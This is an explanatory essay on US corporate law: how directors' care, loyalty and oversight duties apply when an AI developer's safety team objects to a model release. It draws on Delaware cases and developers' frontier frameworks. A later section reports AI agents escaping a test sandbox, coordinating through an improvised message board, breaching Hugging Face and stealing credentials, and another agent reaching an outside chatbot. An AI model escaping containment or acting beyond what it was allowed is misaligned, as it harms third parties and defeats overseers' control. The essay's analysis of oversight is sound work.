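# Board fiduciary duties when internal safety teams object to a model release

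## Who decides on a release and what directors owe

Under United States corporate law, directors owe their corporation fiduciary duties, which require them to act with care and loyalty. Companies that build large AI models employ safety staff who test the models for dangerous abilities. Those staff sometimes object internally that a model should not be released, or should not be released yet or without further safeguards. If the company releases the model anyway and is harmed as a result, stockholders may claim that the directors breached their duties. Whether they did depends mostly on what the directors knew and what they did about it.

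The directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, so a member of the public harmed by the model has to rely on other areas of law. The leading cases predate modern AI and concern a railcar lessor, a maker of electrical equipment, a health care company and a bank, so applying them to a model release takes some inference.

### From the safety team to the board

At a large developer, the safety team usually starts by testing the model and comparing the results with the thresholds in the company's frontier framework, a published document that explains how the developer tests for severe risks and when it will hold a model back. The chief executive or a small group of executives then normally decides whether to release the model, while also considering customers, competitors and a launch date. The board of directors oversees the executives, hires the chief executive and can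 stop a release.

A board usually does not vote on a model release. Delaware's corporation statute requires a company's affairs to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, and the words "under the direction of" allow the board to delegate almost everything. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that the board itself need authorize only the most significant acts, such as mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive.

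In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that a board could leave product pricing to managers. The directors of Allis-Chalmers, which had more than 31,000 employees, reviewed profit budgets and sometimes discussed general price levels, but department managers set the prices of particular products. A model release looks more like one of those pricing decisions than like a merger. Developers release new models several times a year, and Delaware corporate law does not specifically require a board vote on product launches. A board can still reserve the decision for itself, and has good reason to do so if a release could ruin the company.

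In a hypothetical case, a Delaware company plans to release a model in ten days. Its safety team writes in a memo that the model crosses a danger threshold in the company's published framework and that the company should hold it back. The company releases the model on schedule. The case has four versions, which differ in what happens between the memo and the release.

- Version A: the memo stops with the executives and never reaches the board.
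- Version B: the directors read the memo, question both the safety team and the executives, and release the model with written reasons.
- Version C: the directors read the memo and do nothing.
- Version D: the directors deliberate as carefully as in B, but the law obliges the company to follow its published framework, so the release is unlawful.

In the first three versions no law makes the framework binding.

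The company here is incorporated in Delaware because most of the large US developers are, and because the law of the state of incorporation governs what directors owe. OpenAI runs its business through OpenAI Group PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation controlled by a Delaware nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects. Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, and Meta are conventional Delaware stock corporations. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation. Elon Musk's xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which changed the law governing its directors' duties when it moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

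### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe two basic duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to give the decision proper attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own and to act in good faith, which means honestly trying to serve the corporation and do their job. A director can therefore breach the duty of loyalty without profiting personally. Bad faith is knowingly failing to do one's duty, and Delaware courts treat it as worse than any degree of carelessness.

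A court reviewing a board decision starts from the business judgment rule, the presumption that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Anyone challenging the decision has to rebut that presumption. Allen explained in *Caremark* that even if a judge or jury thinks a decision "stupid" or "egregious", directors are not liable so long as they used a rational process or made a good faith effort to advance the company's interests. He thought judges and juries were poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions, and that investors would lose in the long run if courts tried. He also quoted Judge Learned Hand's remark that directors are general advisers to a business, not specialists like lawyers or doctors. On that view, a director of an AI company does not have to be able to run a safety evaluation, but does have to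 make an honest effort to understand its findings.

Directors can lose the presumption by failing to inform themselves, and the standard example is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom was chief executive of Trans Union, which mainly leased railcars. In September 1980 he arranged to sell the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, or about $690 million, when the market price was around $38. He had worked out the figure himself from what a buyer could finance with borrowed money, and no one had valued the company. Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for a Saturday without telling the directors why.

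An hour before the board met, Van Gorkom told his senior managers about the deal. All of them opposed it except two who already knew of it. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, thought the price was too low and the timing wrong, and he objected to terms that would discourage other bidders. The board then heard a twenty-minute talk from Van Gorkom, who had not read the merger agreement. The directors had no documents. Romans told them he considered $55 to be at the low end of the fair range. No director asked him why or asked to see his study. After about two hours, they approved the sale.

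The Delaware Supreme Court held, three to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent, the standard for breaching the duty of care. It did so even though the outside directors included four chief executives and a former dean of the University of Chicago's business school, and even though the price was well above market. The court judged the directors on what they could reasonably have learned by that Saturday and held that their later steps did not cure the failure. It also rejected the argument that they had relied on their officers. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, but a report must be relevant to the question before the board, and directors cannot rely on it blindly.

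The passage on Romans is the part of the opinion most relevant to an internal objection. The court reasoned that if any director had questioned him, he would presumably have passed on senior management's widespread view that the offer was inadequate. Romans was in the room, and the other objectors were in the building. A board would be in much the same position if it listened to a chief executive's short talk on launch readiness and asked nothing of the head of safety, who was also present.

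A statute required Trans Union's directors to approve the merger themselves, and selling a whole company is a larger step than most product launches, so a court might well accept less preparation for a release. In any case, the directors in version B were much better prepared than Trans Union's. They had the objection in writing, heard both sides and gave reasons, so the business judgment rule should protect them even if the safety team turns out to have been right and the company loses billions.

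The Trans Union directors settled for $23.5 million. Delaware's legislature soon allowed corporations to adopt exculpation, a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Stockholders seeking damages from directors therefore now have to argue bad faith in most cases, and it is the central question in oversight cases.

### The duty to oversee

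In Version A, the directors did not know of the memo, so they made no decision that a court could review. The question is whether they should have had a way to learn of it. Delaware courts first answered this kind of question in the directors' favor. Starting in 1956, employees of Allis-Chalmers conspired with other manufacturers to fix prices and rig bids, and the company pleaded guilty to eight federal indictments. Stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. They had no evidence that any director knew of the conspiracy, so they argued that the board should have had a system of watchfulness to catch such conduct.

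The Delaware Supreme Court refused to hold the directors liable. It held that directors may trust their subordinates until something gives them cause for suspicion, and before then they need not run a "corporate system of espionage". The stockholders argued that two consent decrees from 1937, in which the company had agreed not to fix prices, should have served as a warning. Only three of the current directors knew of the decrees, and those three had satisfied themselves that the company had done nothing wrong at the time, so the court did not consider the decrees a warning. But it said that a director who ignored obvious danger signs of employee wrongdoing, "either willfully or through inattention", could be liable.

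Under that rule, the directors in version A would not be liable. The rule also gives a board a reason to avoid learning about problems, since the duty begins only once directors suspect something.

Allen dealt with this problem in 1996. Caremark provided health care services, many of them to Medicare and Medicaid patients, and federal law forbade paying doctors to refer such patients. Prosecutors charged that the company had paid one Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million to get him to distribute a growth hormone drug. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Stockholders sued the directors, the two sides settled, and Allen had to decide whether the settlement was fair.

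He read the 1963 case narrowly, as allowing directors to assume that employees are honest but not excusing them from having a reporting system. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise without timely information, and that federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 had raised the penalties for corporate crime and rewarded companies that had compliance programs. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to make sure that an adequate system exists to bring them important information. How detailed the system should be is a business judgment. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system, would show the lack of good faith needed for liability.

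Allen deliberately made the test hard for plaintiffs to meet. He called their claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" and thought a demanding standard would keep qualified people willing to serve on boards. Caremark's directors easily fulfilled their duty because they had an ethics committee, an internal audit plan and expert advice that the company's contracts were lawful, though contestable. Allen approved a settlement that gave stockholders no money, only modest changes to the company's compliance arrangements.

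This was a trial judge's reasoning in a case that settled, so it did not bind the Delaware Supreme Court, which adopted it ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because employees failed to file federally required reports of suspicious transactions. Two men had used accounts at a Tennessee branch to run a Ponzi scheme. At least one employee suspected in 2000 that something illegal might be going on, but the bank did not file its reports in time, and the stockholders who sued conceded that no warning had reached the board.

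The court set out two ways in which directors can breach the oversight duty. Either they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or they had a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations". *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, a post from Harvard University's ethics center, calls the second the "Red Flags" prong, its common name, because plaintiffs typically claim that warnings reached the directors and they knowingly ignored them. In both cases, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

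The Harvard post describes the 1996 decision as an extension of the duty of loyalty, but Allen wrote in terms of care. The Delaware Supreme Court moved oversight under loyalty in 2006, reasoning that a director who knowingly neglects the job is not acting in good faith. Exculpation therefore cannot block the claim, but plaintiffs have to prove the director's state of mind, and the 1963 court's words about "inattention" no longer help them much. Showing that a director carelessly skimmed a safety memo and forgot about it is not enough to prove the claim.

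AmSouth's directors won. The bank had a compliance officer who reported to the board every year, a department of nineteen people, and a board committee that reviewed the program quarterly. The system failed to catch this scheme, but the court refused to treat a bad outcome as proof of bad faith. The directors in Version A would also win if the company had a working route from the safety team to the board and this one memo got lost or an executive withheld it. If the board had never set up any such route, the first branch would apply.

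Version C is harder. The warning arrived, so the directors cannot plead ignorance, but they have two defenses left. The first is that they decided to leave the matter to the executives. Allen's account of oversight liability concerned "unconsidered" inaction, and a deliberate choice not to intervene looks more like a business judgment. It would help the directors a great deal if the minutes showed some discussion, and hurt them if the minutes didn't mention the matter. The second defense is that they had no known duty to act, because the release was legal. In all three oversight cases, the board had missed a violation of law, and a published framework that the company may lawfully depart from is a weaker basis for a claim.

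Directors in version D do not have that second defense, and careful deliberation does not replace it. The 2006 opinion repeated three examples of bad faith from a case decided earlier that year about the Walt Disney Company's board: acting for a purpose other than the corporation's best interests, intentionally failing to act in the face of a known duty, and acting "with the intent to violate applicable positive law", meaning binding statutes and regulations. Directors who understand that the law forbids the release and approve it anyway fit the third example, even if they sincerely expect the company to profit.

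## How a safety team's objection reaches the board

In version A of the hypothetical case, the executives kept the safety team's memo to themselves, and the directors argued in their defense that the company had a working route from the team to the board. Developers design that route themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes nine companies that have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for extra safeguards. These thresholds determine which test results matter, but each company still has to decide who hears about the results and who can act on them.

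### From a test result to the chief executive

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff submit the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees.

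The group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs more study. This is a "holistic" judgment on all the evidence, so a high score alone does not decide it. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could come about, how well the planned safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones or different release conditions.

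An objection can become weaker at this point. "Do not release" is not among the listed outcomes, and the group aims for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If a memo asks the company to hold a model back, the group might instead recommend releasing it to fewer customers with closer monitoring. That may be good advice, but the chief executive would then read a milder objection than the team wrote. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

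The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may not be reappointed. When OpenAI published the framework, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out that it does not name the members.

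*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that its research leaders for the three risk areas all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. If so, much of what the board learns about those risks depends on what Jain passes on.

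OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal use by staff, and external release. A model must now pass a safety review before each new stage, so staff can object well before a launch. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reported that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, which leaves the group's involvement optional. It also reported that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board that can halt a release, oversees these decisions.

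### From the chief executive to the directors

The April 2025 framework gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports. The framework does not require the chief executive to send the committee recommendations he rejects, or to wait for the committee before releasing a model. An objection therefore reaches the directors if an executive forwards it or a committee member asks for it, and a review could come after the launch.

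In practice, OpenAI's safety committee sees at least some models before release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information "prior to final review" had delayed releases many other times. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony. The committee also has some distance from the executives. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee under Kolter, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, left it at that time. If the committee reads only an executive's summary, however, it could still miss the safety team's main point, much as Trans Union's directors missed the views of their own senior managers.

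OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. Under it, an employee can escalate a possible safety incident, and OpenAI then uses a response plan to determine how serious the incident is and which "appropriate internal teams" to notify. The SSC receives material changes to the framework itself. For decisions about particular models, the framework refers readers to the decision rules of April 2025.

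Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model. Before going ahead, they had to send the capability report and the internal feedback on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. Directors who receive that feedback before the release cannot be in the position of version A. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development when safeguards fall short.

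Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* sends the plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold to internal councils of managers and experts, such as the AGI Safety Council. This process does not include Alphabet's directors, who would be the defendants in a stockholder suit, though Alphabet may inform them in other ways.

### What officers have to pass on

The executives who withheld the memo in version A also have fiduciary duties. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2009 that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery held that these include a duty of oversight, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources from 2015 to 2019, alleging that he let a culture of sexual harassment develop and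 ignored warnings about it. Laster rejected Fairhurst's argument that only directors owe an oversight duty and let the claim go forward.

He reasoned that officers run the company day to day and are usually better placed than directors to notice trouble. A board that meets a few times a year depends on them for information. Officers are also agents, and agency law already requires agents to tell their principal what the principal needs to know. Officers must therefore make a good faith effort to gather information and either deal with red flags or report them upward.

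The scope of the duty depends on the officer's job. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, while most other officers answer for their own departments. Laster added that an officer might have to speak up about an especially serious red flag even outside their department. At an AI company, a warning about a dangerous model falls within the responsibilities of the chief executive and the officer who runs safety. A chief financial officer who saw the memo would have less of an obligation, though perhaps still some.

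A plaintiff must prove that an officer acted in bad faith, just as with a director. Laster was willing to infer bad faith partly because the complaint accused Fairhurst of harassing employees himself, and a lawsuit over a model release would seldom include such a damaging allegation. An executive who read the memo but did not forward it because he honestly thought the tests were flawed probably showed poor judgment at worst. One who withheld it to keep the board from interfering with the launch date would face a much greater risk of liability. Most safety researchers are not officers, so the decision does not directly oblige them to go over an executive's head.

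The decision also does not make directors responsible for everything the executives knew. A corporation is generally treated as knowing what its officers know, which matters when a prosecutor or an injured customer pursues the company. A director's personal liability for bad faith depends on what that director knew. At AmSouth, an employee's suspicion of illegal activity did not count against a board that had never heard of it. Stockholders can use minutes, emails and board papers to argue that a warning reached the board, but showing that management knew is usually not enough.

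The chief executive is often also a director. Altman, for example, sits on OpenAI's board, so a memo that reaches him has reached one director. The other directors do not share his liability just because he knew. This gives executives a reason to keep bad news from the board, but their duty to report upward requires them to share it.

### Routes required from outside

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, created a route that at least partly bypasses the executives. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates) to publish and follow a frontier framework. It also requires them to give an anonymous internal channel to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

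An employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company has violated the act, or that its activities present a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

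The team in the hypothetical case has ten days, but under quarterly reporting a disclosure made today might not reach the directors for almost three months. By then they would be deciding whether to withdraw a model that customers already use. The report would still change their legal position, because they could no longer say they had not known, and continued inaction would move them from version A toward version C.

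In a company with several entities, it may be unclear which directors receive the reports. The act refers to the directors of the large frontier developer. OpenAI names a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for complying with the act, while the SSC belongs to the nonprofit at the top of the structure. A cautious company would also send the reports to the SSC, whether or not the act requires it.

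SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who report such dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Directors are not on this list, so a researcher who wrote directly to one might have to argue that the director has authority over her. The standard here is somewhat stricter because the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

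The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September. An auditor who reported to the directors would give them a second source on the safety team's concerns. If the auditor reports to the chief executive, the board will still depend on that executive for the findings.

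### Warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025–2026

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the update, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the release had been "the wrong call" and promised to let qualitative concerns block future launches.

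That account does not mention the board. The testers had voiced unease but had not formally objected. A formal objection would also have fitted poorly into the framework, because flattery is not one of its three risk areas. SB 53 was not yet in force, and its channel would have suited their complaint only if they believed the update could contribute to a catastrophe. Ordinary safety problems like this one can do a company great harm, but neither route reliably brings them to the directors.

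In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI's staff had warnings but did not object. The company was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. In May, according to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed that AI agents in separate test environments were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".

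The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. Agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stole internal credentials and copied private code. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had heard about the earlier containment failures. If the responders' advice settled the matter in June, the warning probably went no further than the people closest to it. Stockholders would find it hard to bring a claim against the directors on that basis, since one mistaken judgment by staff does not show that the board had no reporting system. They would have a better argument if similar incidents had occurred for months and the company had no procedure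 for telling the board. One OpenAI employee did say that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

OpenAI later said that the SSC would oversee its investigation, so from then on the committee's members knew that containment had failed. In another lapse on September 20, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that monitors detected it within 15 minutes and that staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Directors accused of ignoring the July warning could point to that response, especially if they could show that they had requested or checked it.

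Concerns about another OpenAI model, Astra, did delay a release. In August the company said that, after internal tests, it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

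On September 28 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company was worried about unauthorized behavior. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The article does not mention the board. The executives may have accepted the objection without any director having to act, or the SSC may have pressed for the delay. If the SSC did, its request was not one of the two formal requests in Kolter's testimony, because he testified in May.

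On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Directors could read the argument for safety in these documents and see where the researchers disagreed with it. A plaintiff could later use the same documents to help prove what the directors had read.

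Two months later, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were voicing much broader fears. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some people thought training should stop entirely. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several described them as out of touch with the risks. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

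There is no public evidence that these employees took their fears to either board. The directors could learn of those fears from the news, but a report of widespread anxiety would be a weak red flag in court because it does not identify a particular model, test result or violation. It still gives a director good reason to ask the head of safety which models the employees had in mind and whether any employee had objected in writing.

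## Boards with no system for hearing about danger: the ice cream and aircraft cases

A board may hear nothing from its safety team because of bad luck or because the directors never tried to set up a reporting system. The first branch of the oversight duty covers the second case. For two decades after *Caremark*, stockholders' claims under this branch seldom went forward, because most large companies could point to some kind of reporting system. Delaware judges let such claims go forward against the directors of an ice cream maker in 2019 and an aircraft manufacturer in 2021. Law firms now cite both decisions when they advise boards about AI.

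### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made ice cream and little else. Between 2009 and 2013, federal and state inspectors found poor sanitation at its plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama, including condensation that dripped into ice cream sandwich wafers. Tests also began to detect listeria, a bacterium that can kill people who eat contaminated food, with five positive results in 2013 and ten in 2014.

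The results went to management but, according to the stockholder who later sued, never to the board. The chief executive, Paul Kruse, and his cousin Greg Bridges, the vice president of operations, were responsible for the plants. An outside laboratory reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant on January 20 and 24, 2014. The board met on January 29, but its minutes do not mention the reports. The minutes for February, March and April do not mention listeria either.

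The directors did hear good news. In April 2014, when three tests found coliform bacteria far above the legal limit, Bridges told the board about "a good report" from the Texas environmental regulator. In September he said that a recent sanitation audit "went well". The board's records show no other discussion of food safety until the company had to recall its products.

On February 13, 2015, Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had also found listeria in its samples. The board met six days later but did not discuss the finding. The company began a limited recall on February 23, and the directors first discussed the problem on February 25. They left the response to management, and in March they passed a resolution supporting Kruse and his staff. On April 20, Blue Bell recalled everything it made. Its ice cream had infected eight people, three of whom died. The company closed all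 its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers, and ran so short of cash that it sold an investor the right to buy 42 percent of its shares.

The stockholder, Jack Marchand, lost in the Court of Chancery. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights pointed out that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory and periodic audits, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. In his view, Marchand was complaining that the company's controls had worked badly, and directors are not liable for that. His reasoning resembled that of the AmSouth decision, in which the bank's controls had also failed.

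The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Leo Strine agreed that a court should not grade a reporting system after the fact. But Slights had relied on what managers did to keep the ice cream clean, and Strine asked what the directors had done to find out whether those measures were working. On the facts alleged, they had done nothing. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to send it safety reports.

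The directors argued that Blue Bell had to follow food safety regulations and that the government inspected its plants. Strine answered that such requirements "are not typically directed at the board". Federal rules required the company to write a food safety plan, identify hazards and have suitable officials monitor its controls. Managers could do all of that without any director learning that the plants had listeria. Compliance therefore showed, at best, that managers were meeting standard requirements, not that the board was checking on them. Blue Bell had also complied with only some of the rules.

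Strine also gave little weight to the managers' updates on operations. He wrote that the oversight duty would be "a chimera" if such updates were enough, because managers at any company will mention some operational matter at every board meeting. Blue Bell's managers had chosen what to report, and they had reported the favorable part. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) concludes from the case that a board cannot rely on what management chooses to tell it about a mission-critical risk.

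The duty Strine described is still modest, since directors need only "try" to put a reasonable board-level system in place. He noted that directors usually win these cases because they can point to a relevant committee, a rule requiring reports, or outside monitors. General Motors' directors, for example, defeated an oversight claim in 2015 even though the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths. GM had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the plaintiffs merely thought it should have been better.

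### Boeing before and between the crashes

Boeing's board had a more elaborate structure than Blue Bell's, with five standing committees, including an audit committee that received regular reports on risk and legal compliance. A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor had pointed the plane downward. Regulators grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet, and Boeing lost billions of dollars in value.

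Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let pension funds' oversight claim against Boeing's directors proceed under both branches in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). On the first, she relied on the fact that no one on the board was responsible for airplane safety. No committee's charter mentioned it. The audit committee concentrated on financial risks and never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX from the plane's development until its grounding. John Briggs, who had left the board in 2011, said that it "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Many other aviation companies had a board-level process for overseeing safety.

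Managers sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but no rule required regular reports. The stockholders also alleged that employees had no way to take safety complaints to the directors. An AI company could easily have the same gap if its audit committee reviewed privacy, cybersecurity and financial controls every quarter but never asked whether the safety team thought the next model was ready.

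The second branch rested on what the directors did between the crashes. After the Lion Air crash on October 29, 2018, they did not confer as a group until an optional call on November 23. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured them that the plane was safe. In February 2019 they considered an internal investigation but put it off while regulators carried out theirs. A second plane crashed on March 10. Zurn concluded that the first crash was a red flag and that the directors, on the facts alleged, had treated it as a publicity and litigation problem without examining whether the plane was safe.

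Directors can both lack a reporting system and ignore a warning, because they can learn of a danger from public news. The Lion Air crash was reported around the world, so Boeing's directors needed no internal system to learn of it. Directors of an AI company could be in a similar position after a public incident such as the Hugging Face breach, even if no one had ever sent them a safety memo.

Both judges ruled on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a court assumes that the complaint's specific allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor. Zurn was deciding what she called the "narrow question" of whether the stockholders had alleged that a majority of directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. Boeing's directors stressed in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had ruled on a "partial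 record". Both cases settled before trial, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, and no court found that any of the directors had acted in bad faith. Federal prosecutors later charged Kruse over his handling of the contamination.

Because these rulings come so early, they depend heavily on written records. Stockholders can demand certain company records before they sue, and Marchand built his complaint on board minutes. If the minutes never mention safety, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it, even if they did so informally. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) therefore stresses that boards should document their oversight in records they can give to stockholders.

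### When a risk is mission-critical

Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell but did not define the term. According to Harvard University's post on AI risk management, Delaware courts have not given a clear standard for what qualifies. The post suggests considering whether the risk involves positive law, whether it concerns a single-segment company's core business, and whether a failure could impair the company's ability to operate.

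A company with several segments can still have a mission-critical risk. Boeing had four segments, and commercial airplanes brought in about 62 percent of its revenue in 2017 and 45 percent in 2019. A workable test, drawn from the two opinions, is that a risk is mission-critical if it concerns safety or legal compliance, comes from a product the company depends on, and could cripple the company. The safety risks at Blue Bell and Boeing met every part of this test, although Boeing's defense business could keep running while the 737 MAX was grounded.

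The label also helps a plaintiff prove bad faith, which is hard to show when directors did nothing and left no record of their thinking. A judge can more readily infer that directors knew about a risk if it was obvious and central to the business. Any director of an ice cream company, for example, would know that contaminated ice cream would be a disaster.

OpenAI and Anthropic fit the test well. They depend on their AI models much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. If a model helped someone carry out a deadly attack, its developer could lose customers and face government restrictions. Even a smaller failure can interrupt the business, as it did when OpenAI paused training in September 2026. Their directors would also struggle to argue that they had never considered the danger, because the companies' own frontier frameworks describe how a model could contribute to severe harm.

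Commentators take a similar view of AI in general. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI can itself be a mission-critical risk once it becomes essential to a company's operations. Mondaq's *Managing Legal Risk in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* expects courts to treat AI this way where it is integral to core products, safety-critical functions or heavily regulated operations, and less so where its role is limited.

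Alphabet is a closer case. It earns most of its revenue from advertising, and it could argue that a dangerous Gemini model threatens only one product among many. Stockholders could reply that Google has built Gemini into its search engine, which carries much of that advertising. That reply is stronger for some dangers than others. Giving millions of people bad medical advice in search results would directly harm Alphabet's main business, but people would probably keep using Google to search if one customer used the model to hack a power company. Alphabet's directors would still need some reporting system, but a court might accept a general process for reviewing major risks, without a committee or regular reports devoted to model safety.

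*Operational AI Washing*, by the law firm Akerman, acknowledges that no final Delaware decision has applied *Caremark* to AI. Blue Bell and Boeing also operated under detailed safety regulation, and Strine described the duty as covering a company's "central compliance risks". Directors of an AI company could argue that where few binding rules exist, a board has little compliance to monitor.

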